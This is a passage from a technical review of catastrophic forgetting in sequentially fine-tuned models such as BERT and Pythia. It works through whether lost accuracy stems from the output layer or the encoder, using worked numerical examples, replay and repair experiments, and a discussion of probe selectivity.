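An invented example with two-entry representations shows the result. Texts of class a have the representation (1, 0.3), texts of class b (1, −0.3), and texts of the new class n (1, 0), so only the second entry distinguishes a from b. After the old task, the weight vectors are (0, 5) for a and (0, −5) for b, and n starts at (0, 0). Training on the new texts changes only the first entry of each weight vector, because the second entry of every new text is zero. Suppose the weight vectors end at (−2, 5) for a, (−2, −5) for b and (2, 0) for n.

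| Old text | Stage | Score of a | Score of b | Score of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a, (1, 0.3) | Before | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Class a, (1, 0.3) | After | −0.5 | −3.5 | 2 |
| Class b, (1, −0.3) | Before | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Class b, (1, −0.3) | After | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The encoder has not changed, but the model now answers n for both old texts, so its observed accuracy on the old task is zero. On the first text, a still scores 3 points higher than b, because both scores fell by 2 points. If the model had to choose between only a and b, the old task's labels, it would pick a with a probability of 95%, as before.

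In this example, every weight vector moved by the same amount. With plain gradient descent, the changes to the weight vectors would add up to zero, so n would gain 4 points if a and b lost 2 each. The equal changes fit Adam, the training algorithm that Tao and colleagues used, which scales the steps so that weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts.

Training changes the old classes' weights more slowly as it succeeds. On the new text (1, 0), the probability of a falls from 33% at the start to less than 2% at the end, and the gradient on w_a shrinks with it.

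Some new texts can also damage the ranking among the old classes. Suppose a text of class n looks like class a, with the representation (1, 0.3). At the start, the model gives it a probability of 79% for a and 4% for b, so the gradient on w_a is 20 times as large as the gradient on w_b. Training therefore lowers a's score relative to b's, and an untypical text of class a such as (1, 0.1), where a's score was only 1 point higher, may be classified as b. For example, encyclopedia entries about athletes could lower the score for "sports" more than the score for "business". Accuracy can therefore fall in the task-incremental setting even if the encoder stays fixed.

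### Forgetting with a frozen encoder

The example implies that a model can forget almost everything through its output layer alone. Liu and Huang (2023), in *Teamwork Is Not Always Good*, tested this by freezing the pretrained BERT and training only an output layer on the event types of Maven, which they split into five sessions. The F1 score over all types learned so far fell from 90.1 after the first session to 52.3, 39.7, 28.0 and finally 22.3. Some decline is unavoidable because the model has to choose among more types after each session. But an output layer trained on the same frozen encoder with all five sessions together reached 76.0. The gap of about 54 points comes entirely from training on the sessions one after another.

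Liu and Huang also tracked the scores of test examples from the first session. The highest score among the newest classes rose with each new session. The score of the correct class fell slightly at first and then levelled off, as expected if the downward push on old classes' scores fades.

So the new classes' rising scores do much of the damage, and protecting the old weight vectors is not enough. Liu and Huang compared several ways of training the output layer:

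| Training of the output layer | F1 after five sessions |
|---|---|
| One session after another, all weight vectors free to move | 22.3 |
| Old weight vectors frozen, but still competing with the new ones | 26.8 |
| Each session's classes competing only with one another | 68.5 |
| All sessions together | 76.0 |

The worked example shows why freezing the old weight vectors helped so little: the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a and b stay at (0, 5) and (0, −5), n has to reach (4, 0) instead of (2, 0) to give the new texts the same probabilities. The old text of class a then scores 1.5 for a and 4 for n, so n still wins by 2.5 points, as it did without freezing. When the new classes compete only with one another, the loss does not depend on whether their scores exceed those of the old classes. Plain gradient descent then cannot raise all the new classes together along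 a direction that all texts share, because their updates cancel out.

Forgetting of the old classes is worse when the model must also decide whether a word refers to an event at all. In this version of the task, later sessions still contain events of the old types, but they are now labeled "other". Because the old classes' weight vectors give these examples high scores, training pushes the vectors away from them. After one more session, the F1 score on the first session's types fell from 50.9 to zero.

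*Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Lesort, George and Rish, 2021) draws a similar distinction for images. It uses "weight modification" for changes to the old weight vectors and "interference" for the confusion that arises when a model learns a new weight vector without seeing the old classes. In experiments on frozen image features, the researchers ruled out weight modification by updating only the weight vector of the right class at each step. This helped most when the output layer scored each class only by the cosine between the features and its weight vector. The cosine ignores vector length, so a new class cannot score higher just because its weight vector has grown longer.

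### When the encoder moves as well

In ordinary sequential fine-tuning, the encoder is not frozen, and the loss has a gradient with respect to the representation too:

∂L/∂h = Σ_c p_c w_c − w_n

A training step therefore tends to move the new text's representation towards w_n and away from the probability-weighted average of the class weight vectors. Because the encoder uses the same parameters for all texts, the representations of old texts move as well.

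Suppose that, in the worked example, later training also flips the sign of the representation's second entry. The old text of class a now has the representation (1, −0.3). With the weight vectors from the end of the example, a scores −3.5, b scores −0.5 and n scores 2. Telling the model that the text belongs to the old task no longer helps, because it now picks b. It also labels texts of class b as a. But the representations of the two classes are as far apart as before, and a new probe with the weights (0, −5) for a and (0, 5) for b classifies both correctly.

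The next table gives the percentage accuracy on the two old texts in each case. The last row adds a case in which training sets the second entry to zero for every text.

| Effect of later training | Own output layer | Own output layer, task known | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight vectors move | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight vectors move, second entry flips | 0 | 0 | 100 |
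| Weight vectors move, second entry vanishes | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Only the last row contains representation forgetting. The other failures lie in the match between the encoder and the output layer.

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analysed when such a mismatch is likely. They treat each input feature, such as the presence of a topic, as a direction in the space of representations, and derive how training on a second task changes these directions in a simplified model. A feature that never occurs in the new task gets no gradient, so it doesn't change unless the training algorithm shrinks all weights. Features change most when they occur in both tasks but support opposite answers, which is when a flip like the one above would make sense. They add that a new output layer can repair the damage if a feature has only rotated or changed in length, but if it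 comes to overlap with other features, they interfere with its signal and no later layer can fully undo this.

In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained a small image network on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Each task had its own output layer, so training on a later task changed the encoder but not the old output layers. Accuracy on the old tasks still dropped quickly. It dropped much less when new output layers were trained for those tasks, so most of the drop came from a mismatch between the changed representations and the old output layers.

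To find out what kind of movement had caused it, Anthes and colleagues then took the old task's representations after later training and applied the rotation, shift and uniform rescaling that best returned them to their old positions. This closed about half of the accuracy gap between the original output layer and a new one. So the representations had partly moved as a whole and partly changed shape, in a way that a new linear layer could still adapt to. Some of the new layers' accuracy came from features the network had learned for other tasks, but it stayed above the level measured before the network trained on the old task.

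Ren and colleagues give a formula that covers both movements. It estimates how one training step on a new example u changes the log-probability of the right answer to an old example o:

Δ ≈ η [(g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u) + (Wᵀg_o) · K (Wᵀg_u)]

Here g is the error signal, a list with one entry per class. The entry is 1 − p for the right class and −p for every other class, where p is the probability the model gives that class. W is the table of all weight vectors, and K describes how strongly the two examples share the encoder's parameters. The first term is the effect of updating the output layer. In the worked example, at the first training step on the text (1, 0), the error signals are (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) for the new text and (0.21, −0.04, −0.18) for the old text of class a. Their dot product is −0.18 and h_o · h_u is 1, so the step lowers the log-probability of the old text's right answer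 by 0.18η. The second term is the effect of updating the encoder. It also depends on the weight vectors, because the error signals pass back through the output layer to reach the encoder.

### Confusion within a task and between tasks

Tao and colleagues looked for these movements in BERT. They distinguish intra-task from inter-task forgetting. In intra-task forgetting, the model no longer separates the classes of one old task, so it might mistake the tennis report for business news. In inter-task forgetting, it no longer separates the texts of different tasks, so it might label the report "athlete", a category from the encyclopedia task.

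To describe where the texts of a class lie, Tao and colleagues fit a cone around their representations. The cone starts at the origin and consists of all vectors x for which

(x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖) ≥ δ

where c is the central axis and δ sets the width. An algorithm searches for the narrowest cone that covers at least 95% of the class's training texts, leaving out the rest as possible labelling errors. Cones describe the data well. After BERT had trained on AG News, the cosine between two stories from the same class was nearly always close to 1, while stories from different classes pointed in visibly different directions. Fine-tuning had thus pulled apart the classes within the broad cone of the pretrained model.

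They then trained this model on 30,000 Amazon reviews without replay and checked whether the news stories kept their places within each class. Before this training, they recorded each story's nearest neighbours in its class, varying the number from 5 to 100. Afterwards, they measured how strongly each story's cosine with the class axis correlated with the cosines of its former neighbours. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.84 in one class, 0.79 to 0.82 in another, 0.72 to 0.74 in a third and only 0.48 to 0.51 in the fourth, where it varied by about 0.10 between runs. Tao and colleagues conclude that texts close together before a new task remain close afterwards, which would explain why BERT shows little intra-task forgetting.

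The correlations support this only in part. The cosine with the axis measures how far a story lies from the centre of its class, but not in which direction. Two stories on opposite sides of the cone can have the same cosine, so the correlation could stay high even if former neighbours had drifted apart. The test also covers only one class at a time, while intra-task forgetting depends on whether different classes stay apart. The high probe scores are better evidence that they do.

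To study inter-task forgetting, Tao and colleagues mapped the representations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Texts from different tasks overlapped after sequential fine-tuning but were largely separate with replay. Tao and colleagues infer that old texts rotate into the region of the new task, where the output layer classifies them as new ones. However, groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the original 768. Zheng and colleagues found that a single probe could still tell apart all 150 classes of CLINC150 after 15 tasks, so at least on that dataset the tasks had not merged in the encoder.

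In image networks, confusion between tasks can lie in the representations as well as the output layer. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, 2021) had already split forgetting in a similar way and tried to measure each part on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Sequential fine-tuning ended at 9.5% accuracy over all classes. Adding LwF, which kept the old tasks' classes separable from one another, raised this to 28.2%, and retraining the output layer on the data of all tasks raised it to 47.2%. Joint training reached 77.4%. Ni and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 30 points, which a new output layer cannot close, to the encoder never having learned to keep representations of different tasks apart.

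Lanzillotta and colleagues found a related pattern in image networks trained without replay. They measured how much of each old class's average representation lay in the directions that separate the current classes. Shortly after the switch to a new task, this share fell to nearly zero, as low as for classes the network had not yet seen. So whatever still distinguishes the old classes must lie in other directions, like the second entry in the worked example. The gap between output forgetting and representation forgetting was much smaller when each task had its own output layer, so much of the gap seems to depend on tasks sharing an output layer.

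### What replay moves

Tao and colleagues repeated the training on news stories and then reviews, this time replaying old examples after every 30,000 reviews, three times in all. They measured the angles between the class axes and the weight vectors before and after each replay. The weight vectors hardly moved, turning by less than 0.001. The cones of the news classes rotated towards their weight vectors, while those of the review classes moved away from theirs. Both effects weakened from one replay to the next, presumably because the two tasks had begun to settle in different regions. (The printed formula subtracts the cosines in an order that would give the opposite sign, so this account follows their description of the result.)

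This suggests that replay works on BERT mainly by bringing the old representations back to the weight vectors, but it does not show that the representations caused the mismatch. At their replay rate of 1%, each replay covers about 300 texts, or ten training steps, so the weight vectors have little time to turn. They have far more time to turn during the 30,000 reviews before each replay.

### Length or direction of the weight vectors?

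Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause in the output layer. A class's score depends on the lengths of its weight vector and of the representation, and on the cosine between them. The representations are fairly similar in length, so newer classes can score higher because their weight vectors are longer or because their cosines are higher. Lesort and colleagues had found clearly longer weight vectors for the last two classes in a sequence of image tasks. Zheng and colleagues checked this on CLINC150 with Pythia-410m and the large BERT, both with an ordinary output layer. After sequential fine-tuning, the weight vectors of newer classes were not longer than those of older ones, and in the large BERT they were even somewhat shorter, so their length does not explain the forgetting in these runs.

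To test the angles, they measured how far the weight vectors shift relative to each class's prototype, or centre. After the model learns task i, they compute the cosine between each of that task's weight vectors and the centre of every class in the dataset, including classes from later tasks. They compute the same table of cosines again k tasks later. The displacement, which they call the moving distance, is the average absolute difference between the two tables:

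D = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n |C_{i+k}(m,n) − C_i(m,n)|

Here C_i(m,n) is the cosine between the centre of class m and the weight vector of class n after task i, M is the number of centres and N the number of weight vectors in task i. D is zero if all the angles stay the same. The displacement of old classes was large in the output layer trained during the task sequence, but small in linear probes trained on the same encoder. Zheng and colleagues conclude that later training pushes the old weight vectors out of their best positions.

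But the displacement is relative, so it would also be large if the weight vectors stayed still and the representations moved. In the worked example, moving only the weight vectors of a and b gives a displacement of 0.36. Flipping only the second entry of the representations, while leaving those weight vectors at (0, 5) and (0, −5), gives nearly the same displacement, 0.38.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the test with a frozen encoder, so that only the weight vectors could move, and the displacement was even larger. The output layer can therefore drift a long way by itself. It remains unclear how much of the displacement in the ordinary runs came from the weight vectors, because a frozen encoder leaves the output layer to do all the adapting, which the two would normally share.

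A displacement of zero does not guarantee good answers either. SEQ*, their variant that freezes the encoder early, also freezes each task's weight vectors once the model has learned them. The angles between old weight vectors and class centres can then no longer change, but Pythia-410m's accuracy over all tasks of CLINC150 still ended at 19% with a linear output layer, compared with 76% with a cosine output layer. New weight vectors can still produce higher scores than the frozen ones by growing longer, as n did in the worked example when it had to reach (4, 0). So length matters once a developer freezes the old weight vectors, although it does not explain forgetting in ordinary sequential fine-tuning here.

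### Which part moved?

Tao and colleagues describe old representations that rotate away from nearly fixed weight vectors, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe stable representations and old weight vectors that training pushes away from them. Ni and colleagues agree with Tao and colleagues, arguing that training on one class leaves the weight vectors of other classes unchanged. This is true if the softmax compares only the classes of the current task. If it compares all classes, as in Tao and colleagues' experiments, the gradient for each old weight vector is p_a h, where p_a is the probability the model assigns to that old class and h is the representation of the current example, so training does change the vector.

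The model's answers depend only on the position of its representations relative to its output layer. Both groups' measurements are therefore evidence that the two are misaligned, but neither set of measurements shows how much the representations or the output layer contributed to the misalignment.

Part of the disagreement may come from the training settings. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for the output layer and 0.00001 for the encoder. With an Adam-type optimizer, the output layer's weights can move about a hundred times as far in each step as the encoder's. Tao and colleagues give a single rate of 0.00003 for their question answering runs. If they also used one rate for both the encoder and the output layer in classification, their output layer would have moved much less than that of Zheng and colleagues.

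If only the output layer's weight vectors have changed, a developer can recover the old tasks by saving a copy of those vectors after each task, without keeping any old texts. If the representations have changed, the saved vectors no longer fit them, and the output layer has to be retrained on old examples.

When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m sequentially with a cosine output layer, accuracy on CLINC150 ended at 6.0%. Freezing only the encoder left accuracy at 6.1%, while freezing only the output layer's old weight vectors raised it to 64.3%. Freezing both gave 62.7%, so letting the encoder change did no measurable harm, and the old weight vectors still fitted its representations. In Kim and Choi's Llama experiment, however, the representations had clearly moved, since old probes no longer fitted them.

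## Can old tasks be restored by repairing only the output layer?

If a model fails an old task because its output layer no longer fits the encoder, changing the output layer alone should restore performance, but this will not help if the encoder has lost the distinctions between the old classes. Researchers have tested this with several repairs, though some change more than the output layer.

### A few steps of replay

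In the classification experiment of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, replaying 100 old texts at a time, about 5,700 in all, closed 71% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training. In one task order, final accuracy with replay was 83.9% on news stories and 95.4% on encyclopedia entries, compared with zero on both without it. This result, which looks like a repair of only the output layer, prompted the probing work on BERT. The recovery was so fast that Tao and colleagues doubted BERT had lost the old tasks. They count four training steps per replay, while de Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe one.

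Replay can't show that the fault lies in the output layer, because each step also updates the encoder. Tao and colleagues found that the old representations moved during replay while the output layer's weight vectors did not, so at least some of the repair happened in the encoder. Replay also runs throughout training, so it prevents some of the damage as well as undoing it.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also tried repairing the model at test time, which they call local adaptation. For each test text, they used a frozen copy of pretrained BERT to find the 32 most similar stored training texts. They trained the model on these for 30 steps, recorded its answer and discarded the changes. Without replay during training, average accuracy reached 68.8%, more than replay achieved.

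Local adaptation gave the model knowledge it had never had. When training ended with the encyclopedia entries, it raised accuracy on them from 8.1% to 95.1%, although a BERT trained on that dataset alone had reached only 30.5%. The labels of the 32 similar texts used for adaptation probably supplied most of the answers. When the researchers picked the 32 texts at random instead, local adaptation added almost nothing to replay (58.2%, against 57.8% for replay alone).

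### A new output layer for a network that has forgotten

A cleaner test is to freeze the encoder and replace only the output layer. Trivedi and Melwani (2026) did this in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, using an 18-layer image network trained from random weights on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, one after another and without replay. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero by the end of training. A new output layer, trained on the first task's images, raised it to 41.5%, or 76% of the original accuracy.

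Trivedi and Melwani also trained linear classifiers on each of the network's four blocks of layers. In the first three blocks, accuracy on the first task was between 60% and 67%, about the same at the end of the sequence as right after that task. In the last block, it fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. They conclude that the network had mainly lost access to its knowledge, not the knowledge itself.

These results support a weaker conclusion. Replacing the output layer of a frozen network is the same procedure as training a linear probe on its last representation, so the two results are not independent evidence. The old output layer scored 0% on a task with ten classes, where guessing would give 10%, which suggests that it had to choose among the classes of all ten tasks. The new layer chose among only ten classes, so part of the recovery comes from an easier classification task. Replacing the output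 layer also did not undo the 15-point drop in the last block, which is a loss in the representation.

The new classifiers also learned much from the old images. A classifier on the first block reached 66.7%, more than the whole network had scored when it first learned the task. The experiment did not include a network that never trained on the first task, so its results don't show how much of this accuracy came from what the network retained and how much from what the new classifier learned.

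Trivedi and Melwani tried to restore an earlier task by moving all of the final network's weights toward a saved copy from that task, but accuracy on it stayed near chance at every setting they tested.

### How many old examples does the output layer need?

Trivedi and Melwani's new output layer trained on the first task's training set. A developer who has kept all the old data could simply retrain the model on everything, so a repair is more useful if it needs only a few old examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how the size of the store affects the encoder and the output layer. (Their paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Asymptotic analysis of shallow and deep forgetting in replay with neural collapse*.)

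In one study, image networks learned ten tasks in a row while replaying a fixed percentage of the images from each earlier task. Some networks started from random weights and others were pretrained. Replaying a small percentage prevented much of the representation forgetting, and the pretrained networks showed almost none at any percentage. Output forgetting fell much more slowly as the percentage grew, and it matched representation forgetting only when the networks replayed nearly all the old data.

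The table shows the size of the gap for one variant, using published losses in accuracy points. This variant has four tasks of 25 CIFAR-100 classes each, a representation compressed to only ten numbers, and a store of 5% of the old images, which is 25 images per class in the class-incremental setting.

| Setting | Output forgetting | Representation forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
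| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

A loss of 26 points in the representation is still large, so the claim that tiny stores protect the encoder does not hold for this network, which started from random weights. The claim fits the pretrained networks better, and BERT is pretrained.

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to the effect of long training on the stored examples. Once a network stops making errors on its training data, the representations of each class converge towards a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. The fewer examples are stored, the more tightly their representations cluster. Old examples that were not stored still vary in directions where the stored ones no longer differ, and training gives the output layer no information about those directions.

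Suppose the representations of the stored examples from two old classes have shrunk to (1, 0) for class a and (−1, 0) for class b. The model predicts a over b if the difference between their weight vectors, w_a − w_b, has a positive dot product with the representation. Any difference of the form (1, k) classifies the stored examples correctly, so training on them does not determine k. Suppose four texts that were not stored have the representations (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.8) for class a, and (−0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, −0.8) for class b. With k = 0, the model classifies all four correctly. With k = −1, it gets two wrong, though it still classifies every stored example correctly. Training a probe on all the old data, which includes this variation, would give a value of k near zero.

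They tested this explanation with linear discriminant analysis, which builds an output layer from each class's average representation and a covariance matrix that describes how the representations' entries vary together. Accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the covariance, and dropped further when they computed the averages from the stored examples instead of all the data. When they computed both the averages and the covariance from the stored examples, the new output layer did worse than the network's own.

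The measured gap therefore depends partly on the training data, because the probe was trained on all the old images, while the network's output layer was trained on only the stored ones. An encoder can keep the old classes separable and still be hard to repair with only a few old examples.

### Correcting answers at test time

Chen, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Retention & Correction*, proposed a repair that needs no stored examples. Their method, ARC, uses the unlabelled inputs the model receives after training and treats two kinds of answer differently.

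If the model assigns an input to an old class with high probability, ARC uses that class as the label for one training step on the output layer. If the model predicts a class from the newest task, ARC checks whether the input might belong to an old class instead. Let c be the probability of the predicted class, and ĉ the highest probability of any old class after removing the newest task's classes from the softmax. If c/ĉ is below a threshold, ARC scores each task again, leaving the classes of later tasks out of the softmax, and picks the task with the highest score.

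This check can miss the model's most confident mistakes, as the tennis report from the first section shows. The report scored 4 for "sports", 2 for "business" and 7 for "athlete", the newest task's class, which gives c = 0.95 and ĉ = 0.88, a ratio of 1.07. That is above every threshold Chen and colleagues tested (0.6 to 1.0), so ARC would keep this wrong answer. If "athlete" had scored only 4.5, the ratio would be 0.67, and ARC would reconsider the answer at a threshold of 0.8.

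Chen and colleagues tested ARC on a pretrained image transformer by adding it to eight training methods. On ten tasks from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renderings of 200 kinds of object, ARC raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning with 4,000 stored images from 61.5% to 63.9%. Across the eight methods, the average gain was 2.6 points on ImageNet-R and 2.7 points on ten tasks from CIFAR-100.

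ARC also roughly halved the measured forgetting of plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, from 28.6 to 15.2 points. But final accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, so most of that reduction must come from lower accuracy on each task right after training, by about ten points. ARC changes some answers from new classes to old ones, and some of the original answers were correct. Of the inputs it treated as misclassified examples of old classes, 71% actually were.

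These gains are small compared with what the encoder seems to allow. Linear probes on pretrained image transformers and other image networks, trained on the same tasks without replay, performed nearly as well as joint training. ARC's modest results are therefore poor evidence of damage in the encoder, because the repair method is weak. It has no labels to learn from and has to guess which inputs belong to old tasks.

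### Protecting the output layer during training

Zheng and colleagues prevent the mismatch instead of repairing it afterwards. Their method, SEQ*, freezes the encoder after the first task (after one pass through the data for BERT, three for generative models) and freezes each task's weight vectors once the model has learned them. Two further choices concern the output layer:

- SEQ* uses a cosine output layer if the model must choose among all classes without stored examples, and an ordinary linear layer otherwise. Entity recognition also gets a linear layer, because words that belong to no entity type serve as examples from earlier tasks.
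- Optionally, it creates the weight vectors of all future classes at the start and includes them in the softmax during the first task.

The next table compares SEQ* with sequential fine-tuning and the best of the other methods on each dataset, all without stored examples. Scores are accuracy with Pythia-410m on the sentence datasets and F1 with BERT on the entity datasets. Zheng and colleagues give no joint-training scores, so the last column shows the probe score after SEQ* where they measured it.

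| Dataset | Sequential | Best other method | SEQ* | SEQ* with future classes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 19.7 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | – |
| CLINC150 | 9.3 | 47.1 | 76.0 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| Banking77 | 14.9 | 57.0 | 53.8 | 67.1 | – |
| FewRel | 13.4 | 37.1 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 77.5 |
| TACRED | 12.6 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 44.3 | – |
| OntoNotes 5 | 4.4 | 58.1 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| I2B2 | 5.3 | 49.1 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
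| Few-NERD | 3.0 | 34.7 | 28.1 | 28.2 | – |

With the future classes included, SEQ* closes 92% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and the probe on CLINC150, 90% on OntoNotes 5, 96% on I2B2 and 76% on FewRel. After the first task of CLINC150, SEQ* trains only 10,240 weights per task (ten classes times 1,024 entries), while the other methods train about 400 million. Training took 24 minutes, compared with 68 to 199 minutes for the other methods.

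SEQ* does worst where the encoder would have to learn something new. Few-NERD has 66 fine-grained entity types, such as "airport" and "hotel", which the pretrained model may not distinguish well. In the topics dataset, "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" are similar classes that belong to different tasks, and a model with frozen weight vectors can't adjust the boundary between them. SEQ* also failed on the small GPT-2, scoring 10.2% on CLINC150 while the probe scored 86.8%. Zheng and colleagues found it hard to reduce the training error with a cosine layer on that model. So a usable encoder doesn't guarantee that a given way of training the output layer will work.

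A developer who keeps adding tasks may not know how many future classes to include. Leaving them out lowers accuracy on FewRel from 62.0% to 46.1%.

### What the repair does for BERT

Zheng and colleagues also froze different parts of BERT separately in sentence classification experiments. Each model could store one example per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Topics | CLINC150 | Banking77 | FewRel | TACRED |
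|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 23.6 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Replay (ER) | 51.9 | 63.1 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| Best other replay method | 64.8 | 71.8 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 42.1 |
| Encoder frozen from the start | 40.0 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Old weight vectors frozen | 53.9 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 46.1 | 45.7 |
| Both frozen from the start | 61.8 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
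| SEQ* | 63.1 | 69.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 | 40.6 |

Freezing only the old weight vectors gives the highest score of all on CLINC150 and TACRED, even though the encoder kept changing through every task. On CLINC150 it raises accuracy from 11.1% with sequential fine-tuning to 78.1%, but part of that gain may come from replaying stored examples, which would weaken the evidence that the output layer caused the forgetting. The setting includes stored examples, and sequential fine-tuning scores so far below experience replay (ER) that it probably did not replay them. If the model with frozen weight vectors did, ER is the fairer comparison. In that case, freezing adds 15 points on CLINC150 and between 2 and 10 on the other datasets, and replay accounts for most of the remaining gain over sequential fine-tuning.

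Even the best of these scores is far below those from joint training. BERT reached 95.7% on CLINC150 when Wu and colleagues trained it on all classes together. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that joint training of BART, a model of similar size, reached 95.3% on CLINC150 and 91.4% on Banking77.

The encoder accounts for some of the shortfall. When Zheng and colleagues gave BERT the task's identity, SEQ* scored 86.5% on FewRel. LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the encoder for each task, scored 94.0%. The first task had not fully prepared the encoder for the later ones, and training the output layer could not make up for this.

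Adapting the encoder to the first task still helped. Liu and Huang had earlier proposed a similar method for entity recognition, ICE, which freezes BERT from the start along with the old weight vectors. The better version of ICE scored 51.8 on OntoNotes 5 and 49.1 on I2B2, compared with 67.0 and 71.8 for SEQ* without future classes. The two methods scored about the same on Few-NERD.

### Success without old knowledge, failure without loss

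A well-built output layer can also reach a high score on an encoder that was never trained on the tasks. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* describes KLDA, a method that leaves the pretrained model unchanged and builds the output layer from statistics of each class's representations. Its strongest version matches the accuracy of joint training without replaying any old examples, so that accuracy comes from pretraining and the class statistics. After the output layer of a fine-tuned BERT is repaired, its score is therefore evidence of retained learning only to the extent that it exceeds the score from the same repair on the original pretrained model.

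*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that forgetting in robot models comes mainly from the large pretrained part, which processes images and instructions, rather than from the action head, which turns the result into movements. The researchers swapped these parts between copies of the model saved before and after training on a new task. In all four categories of task, combining the new pretrained part with the old action head hurt the old task more than the reverse.

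Exchanging parts of the model tests whether they still work together, but an old head can fail because the representations have shifted, even if they still contain the information it needs. The same researchers therefore took the pretrained part as it was after training on the new task, retrained the model on the old task and measured how fast it learned. They conclude that the models preserve relevant knowledge of earlier tasks even though their performance drops.

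## Does a high probe score prove that knowledge was kept?

A high probe score does not by itself prove that knowledge was kept, because the score depends not only on the state of the encoder but also on the labels used to train the probe and on what other tasks have taught the encoder. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, gives the made-up example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a baseline and an upper bound. For BERT, the pretrained model's score serves as the baseline and the single-task model's score as the upper bound, but these may not be enough, for several reasons.

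### The probe may learn the task itself

Tao and colleagues trained each probe on all 115,000 texts of the old dataset. With that many labelled examples, a probe might learn to classify news stories by itself, as long as the encoder preserved enough information about each text. Its score would then be weak evidence of what BERT had kept.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a probe can score well by memorising words. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these random tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random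 ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorised most of the random tags. This supports using linear probes on BERT, although even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that a probe should measure how easily information can be decoded, and that a large probe obscures this by learning the task itself.

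Tao and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang and call their single-task results control tasks. But those results use the real labels, so they are ceilings and do not measure selectivity.

Measuring selectivity for text classification is not straightforward. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and use it in the test because the same word occurs many times, but a news story usually occurs only once. If every story had a random topic, no probe could predict the topics of new stories, so the control score would stay at chance however much the probe had learned by itself. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on labels shuffled across whole sequences scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task with a 50% baseline.

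A variant of the shuffled-label control shuffles labels only among examples that share a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for probes on a model's internal states at successive points in its reasoning, where position alone is a partial clue to the answer. Shuffling labels among states at the same position keeps that clue but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. For BERT, one could shuffle topic labels among news stories of similar length or from the same agency.

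*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain information about a random task. A probe that really learned the task on its own should succeed on any representation.

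A simpler control is to give the probe fewer examples. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. For parts of speech, this made probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. For a harder grammatical task, accuracy fell significantly. They also describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which an untrained network almost matched a trained one on parts of speech until the researchers reduced the probe's training data. The trained network then scored much higher than the untrained one.

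Training the probes on one percent of the data in Tao and colleagues' experiment would leave 1,150 texts per dataset, or about 290 for each news topic. If BERT still encodes the news topics, its probe should lose less accuracy from this reduction than a probe on an encoder that never learned them.

### Encoders with random weights

Zheng and colleagues ran a related test on five sizes of Pythia model, using copies from steps 0 (random weights), 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000 (the end of pretraining). They measured the accuracy of a linear probe on each copy before and after sequential fine-tuning, once with the requests in CLINC150 and once with the relations in FewRel.

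After training on the sequence of tasks, even models that started from random weights reached high probe accuracy on CLINC150. Pretraining made a considerable difference on FewRel, where the label depends on how two things in a sentence are related.

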